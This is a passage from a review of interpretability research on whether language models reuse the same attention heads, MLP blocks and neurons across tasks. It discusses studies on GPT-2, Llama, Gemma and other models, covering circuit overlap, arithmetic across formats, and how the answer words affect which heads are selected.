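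The two circuits contain 32 heads in total, and 25 of them (78%) belong to both. The names circuit has three inhibition heads and one other head that the colours circuit lacks, and the colours circuit has three content gatherers of its own. Two random sets of heads of this size would share only about two. Not every pair of tasks overlaps this much. The names circuit has almost nothing in common with a circuit that other researchers had found in the smaller GPT-2 for producing a number greater than a given number in the text.

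Two tasks could use the same head for different purposes, so Merullo and colleagues tested whether the heads work together in the same way in both tasks. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours on the list, but it named the right one only 49.6% of the time. The researchers forced the three inhibition heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a *negative mover head*, which lowers the score of any word it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

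The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than the effect on the mover heads, because the experimenters had to know which colours were wrong. Changing the negative mover head alone raised accuracy to 78.1% by lowering the scores of the wrong answers. Changing only the inhibition heads made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours, roughly tripled their contribution to the right answer, and raised accuracy to 81.5%. The inhibition heads therefore affect the mover heads in much the same way for colours as for names.

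But GPT-2 doesn't use this connection for colours on its own. Without the intervention, the inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours and made the answers slightly worse. The edited model, like the network whose weights Csordás and colleagues copied by hand, shows only that two tasks can share a function. The evidence for actual reuse is the 25 heads the tasks have in common, especially those that detect repetition and those that copy the answer.

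Merullo and colleagues suspect that the inhibition heads act too early. These heads are in layers 12 and 13, while the content gatherers identify the object the question is about in layers 11 to 13. The model can't go back to the inhibition heads after identifying that object, so it would need a second set in a later layer.

### How the size of a component affects overlap

Li and Subramani (2026) object in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that earlier studies took shared components as evidence of a shared method without checking whether every task needs those components. They compared six tasks in five models with two to four billion weights: addition, Boolean logic, the names task, a multiple-choice task about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted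 of the components selected in at least half of its examples.

They did this once with whole heads and MLP blocks, and once with single neurons:

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Number in each model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Part of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is missing, compared with other tasks' circuits | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

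Removing the heads and blocks for one task harmed the other tasks about as much as that task. Removing the neurons for one task mostly harmed that task, although removing the neurons for the names task had no effect even on that task. A second way of scoring components showed the same contrast. The damage to the task itself and the damage to the other tasks differed by 5.4 points for heads and blocks and by 26.8 points for neurons.

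In Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits share 17 components, of which 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. The 14 blocks are half of the model's 28. One of the heads attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about the task. The other two attend to relevant words whatever the task is.

This overlap is weak evidence that tasks share weights, because an MLP block is so large. Each block in Llama-3.2-3B has 8,192 neurons and about 75 million weights, six times as many as the entire network that Csordás and colleagues trained to add and multiply. If two tasks each depended on 100 independently chosen neurons in a block, they would have about one neuron in common, an intersection over union below 1%. But a comparison of blocks would show complete overlap, because both tasks need the block.

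This doesn't undermine the comparison of names and colours in GPT-2 in the same way, because Merullo and colleagues looked only at attention heads, which are smaller than MLP blocks. Their 78% is therefore not inflated by blocks that every task needs. But a head still has many weights, and two tasks may use different mixtures of its inputs. Li and Subramani counted a head as shared only if it appeared in all six circuits, so their three shared heads aren't directly comparable with Merullo and colleagues' 25.

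Comparing neurons is closer to comparing weights, but the overlap is hard to interpret. If only 3.9% of the neurons in one example's circuit belong to the circuit for the whole task, we would expect little overlap between different tasks even if they had a lot in common. The removal test is more convincing because it shows that the few neurons that recur across a task's examples matter mainly to that task.

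The choice of scoring method makes overlap even harder to interpret, because it affected the circuit more than the task did. At the level of heads and blocks, the two methods produced circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23. When Li and Subramani used one of these methods for two different tasks, the circuits overlapped by 0.56 on average.

Most of the components that belonged to only one task's circuit were not specific to that task either. Addition was the exception, since removing the components found only in its circuit reduced accuracy on addition by 95%, compared with an average of 25% on the other tasks. So even large components show some specialisation, at least for arithmetic.

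### Related tasks and unrelated ones

Researchers can also compare neurons to test whether similar tasks share more of them than different tasks do. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They sorted the tasks into language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about people, because studies of the human brain link these categories to different brain networks. For each task, they then selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores.

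Neuron overlap averaged 12.9% between two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% between tasks from different domains. If each task's neurons were chosen independently, the overlap would be about 0.05%. Even tasks from different domains therefore shared around 60 times as many neurons as expected by chance, so the tasks are far from fully separated.

Han and colleagues also replaced the activity of one task's neurons while the model did another task, using values from a version of the problem with a different answer. Accuracy dropped by an average of 25.9% when the tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5% when they didn't. These drops are larger than removing the neurons' activity would cause, because the replacement activity pushes the model towards a wrong answer. In one model, the drop within formal reasoning was 32.9% with this method but 6.2% when the neurons were set to zero, although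 the difference between domains remained.

The contrast also depends on how many neurons count as important. With the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 2.6% at that size, which partly explains why the two figures are closer. Han and colleagues think the larger sets also include less specialised neurons that many tasks use.

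Han and colleagues suggest that the separation keeps different kinds of reasoning from interfering with each other during learning and use. That is plausible given the forgetting seen in smaller networks, but Han and colleagues studied only finished models and did not test it. Saving energy, one explanation for specialisation in brains, can't be the reason here because the training loss doesn't penalise the number of active neurons.

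### The same task in different words

If a model has one set of components for a task, it should use them however someone phrases the request. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* with 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving the opposite of a word. They presented each task either as an instruction or as a series of examples, such as "Korea: Seoul; Japan:".

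Yang and colleagues translated the output of each attention head into the words it most strongly promotes, and looked for heads whose words describe the task, which they call *lexical task heads*. For the opposites task, some of these heads promoted "opposite" and "reverse" rather than any particular answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on average 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for both ways of asking. Unrelated tasks often used different heads, while similar tasks, such as two that involve recalling facts, shared many.

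The common heads also did the same job. The prompt "Japan:" doesn't specify a task, but when Yang and colleagues inserted the heads' average activity from prompts about capitals, the model began to name the capital. This worked about as well whether the activity came from instructions or examples. Activity from the related task of naming a country's currency did not have this effect, although the two tasks share some of the heads.

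The 73% applies only to heads selected because their output describes the task. Earlier work examined another group of heads that also carry information about the task, and the model uses mostly different heads from this group for instructions than for examples. A model can therefore reuse some components for a task while using different ones to extract the task from each kind of prompt.

One lexical task head produced words for "cities" when the task was to name a capital, and words for "companies" when it was to name a product's maker. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that a shared head needn't work the same way in every task. But the head might perform one operation in both cases, such as identifying the kind of answer required, since the same function can give different outputs for different inputs.

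Arithmetic provides a closer parallel to double addition. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The function is the same in each format, but the symbols for the numbers are different. They selected the top 1% of MLP neurons for each format and measured the overlap with the neurons for digits:

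| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with digits | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

The overlap expected by chance is about 0.005, so the models share some neurons between formats, though most of the selected neurons differ. Models with more overlap tended to solve more of the problems written in words.

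The same was true of individual problems. In English, 12 of the 13 models relied significantly more on the digit neurons for problems they got right than for those they got wrong. A model almost always failed when it hardly used these neurons, but it could also fail when it did use them, perhaps because it misread a number. On this evidence, an arithmetic circuit is useful for a new format only if the model can get the numbers into it, which is a form of the routing problem.

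The correlations don't establish that sharing neurons causes success. Some of the low overlap may result from failure, since a model that can't add in Italian has no Italian addition circuit to compare. The model's uncertainty about its answer explained about as much of the variation in success as the digit neurons did in English, and considerably more in Spanish and Italian. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they know which neurons two formats use, but not what those neurons compute.

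### The same heads under two instructions

*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) changes the task while keeping the text almost constant. Each prompt states whether there is an arrow from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. The model has to decide either whether both steps of the path from A through B to C are present, or whether the direct arrow from A to C is. Both tasks use the same facts and possible answers.

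Researchers slightly changed the activity at one of four places, three attention heads and a later point in the residual stream, and measured the response at the others. In the smallest of five models, the effect of the earliest head on the latest one more than doubled when the question was about the direct arrow instead of the path, while its effect on the head in between nearly disappeared. The weights were the same for both questions, and the effects differed because the surrounding activity had changed.

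In another experiment, an instruction told the model to read either Fact 1 or Fact 2 and report whether the arrow in that fact was present. Mohapatra and Bassett kept the instruction to read Fact 1 but added the average difference in activity between the two instructions to an early layer. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B then answered about Fact 2. In Gemma, the share of the response that depended on Fact 2 rose by 79 percentage points in one head and by 97 in a later one. In Qwen, it rose by 69 and 92 points.

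Mohapatra and Bassett describe this as a change in what shared heads do, but for these two tasks it also looks like reuse. Reading Fact 1 and reading Fact 2 are the same operation on different inputs, as a+b and c+d are. If a network uses the same head for both, that head should respond to whichever fact the question is about. Attention makes reuse easier here than in double addition because each fact has its own position in the text.

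The change in how heads affect one another is harder to explain as simple reuse. Mohapatra and Bassett measured how a later head responds to an earlier one, before and after the edit, and used these measurements to predict the later head's response to another change. In Gemma, the measurement from the matching condition gave 53.6% less error than the average of both conditions. In Qwen, it gave only 5.0% less, so the amount of change varies greatly between models.

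We also can't tell from this experiment how much the two tasks share, because Mohapatra and Bassett compared a few heads they had chosen in advance and didn't search for a separate circuit for each task. None of these heads was essential on its own, since restoring one to its original output undid at most about 1.6% of the edit's effect on the answer.

### Shared text and shared answers

Two tasks may share components just because they use the same kind of text or answer. A head that helps a model choose between "yes" and "no" could appear in the circuit for every yes/no question, whatever its topic.

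Li, Khargonekar and Shen (October 2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, encountered this problem with Pythia-410M, a small open model. They gave it long rows of the letters B and C and measured how its preference between two answer words changed with the number of each letter. Neither answer was correct, because the aim was only to find attention heads through which the letter counts affect the answer. They then tested these heads on ordinary English by giving the model 16 reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and asking whether more of them supported one state than the other.

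Removing eight attention heads chosen using only yes/no questions about letters lowered accuracy on the reports by 8.2 percentage points. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points, and removing heads chosen using the reports lowered it by 15.2. The two tasks therefore depend on some of the same heads. But Li and colleagues write that their results "do not distinguish shared evidence processing from shared answer readout", so the shared heads may compare amounts of evidence or only turn the result into "yes" or "no".

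Another of their tests suggests that the answer words matter a great deal. They first chose heads using "various" and "successful" as the possible answers. Then they kept the rows of letters, changed the answer words and chose heads again:

| New answer words | Overlap with the original heads | Effect removed by the original heads | Effect removed by the new heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 0.61 | 77% | 81% |
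| A / B | 0.39 | 70% | 86% |
| cat / dog | 0.24 | 38% | 64% |

The effect here is the change in preference caused by the letter counts. When the answers were cat and dog, most of the selected heads were different, although the letters and the comparison between them had not changed. Some of the difference is noise, since the overlap could fall to 0.56 even when the selection was repeated with the same answer words. The method also favours heads close to the answer, because it shortlists heads by how directly their output supports one answer word over the other and intervenes only at the last position in the text.

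Other comparisons have similar weaknesses. In GPT-2, both tasks require copying a word from the text, so they would need mover heads even if the rest of their circuits were unrelated. The greater-than task shares almost no components with the names task, but it also has a different kind of answer, which could explain the low overlap as easily as a difference in how the model finds the answers.

Han and colleagues checked whether similar wording explains their domains. GPT-2 can represent the meaning of words about people and objects but can't do the reasoning tasks. It separated language from reasoning, but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. In the large models, neuron overlap also reflected the domains beyond what prompt similarity could explain. Shared vocabulary is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

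The form of the questions and answers is more of a concern. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples before the question, and three of the nine social tasks use a similar one. Many arithmetic and code tasks have numerical answers. Han and colleagues also measured neurons at the last position before the answer, where components that produce the answer are likely to stand out.

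### What would separate the two explanations

The arithmetic networks raised the question of whether sharing follows the function or the inputs and outputs, and the same four combinations are useful for language models:

| | Same kind of text and answers | Different text or answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same function | one task on new examples (Li and Subramani) | sums in digits and in words (de Varda and colleagues) |
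| Different functions | a path and a direct arrow in the same facts (Mohapatra and Bassett) | addition and science questions (Li and Subramani) |

Each of the four combinations has been studied, but none of these studies covers them all with one method, and Mohapatra and Bassett did not measure overlap. Comparing overlap figures between studies wouldn't help, because overlap varies so much with the size of the components, how many are selected and how they are scored.

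Han and colleagues already have most of the tasks needed to test whether neuron sharing depends more on the function or on the text and answers. Their collection covers addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with two numbers, in both digits and words. They place all of these in formal reasoning, and their main results compare domains without separating operation from format. If the function matters more, addition in digits should share more neurons with addition in words than with multiplication in digits. If the text and answers matter more, it should share more with multiplication in digits.

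Researchers could vary the format of the question and the answer separately, for example by asking for "forty-four plus twenty-two" but requiring the answer in digits. They could then see whether overlap in the components used comes from the format of the question or of the answer. Testing only problems that the model solves in every format would avoid mistaking a failure to add for a separate way of adding.

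Even a clear result for neurons wouldn't show whether tasks share weights. Testing that would also require masking individual weights, as Lepori and colleagues did in a small language model.
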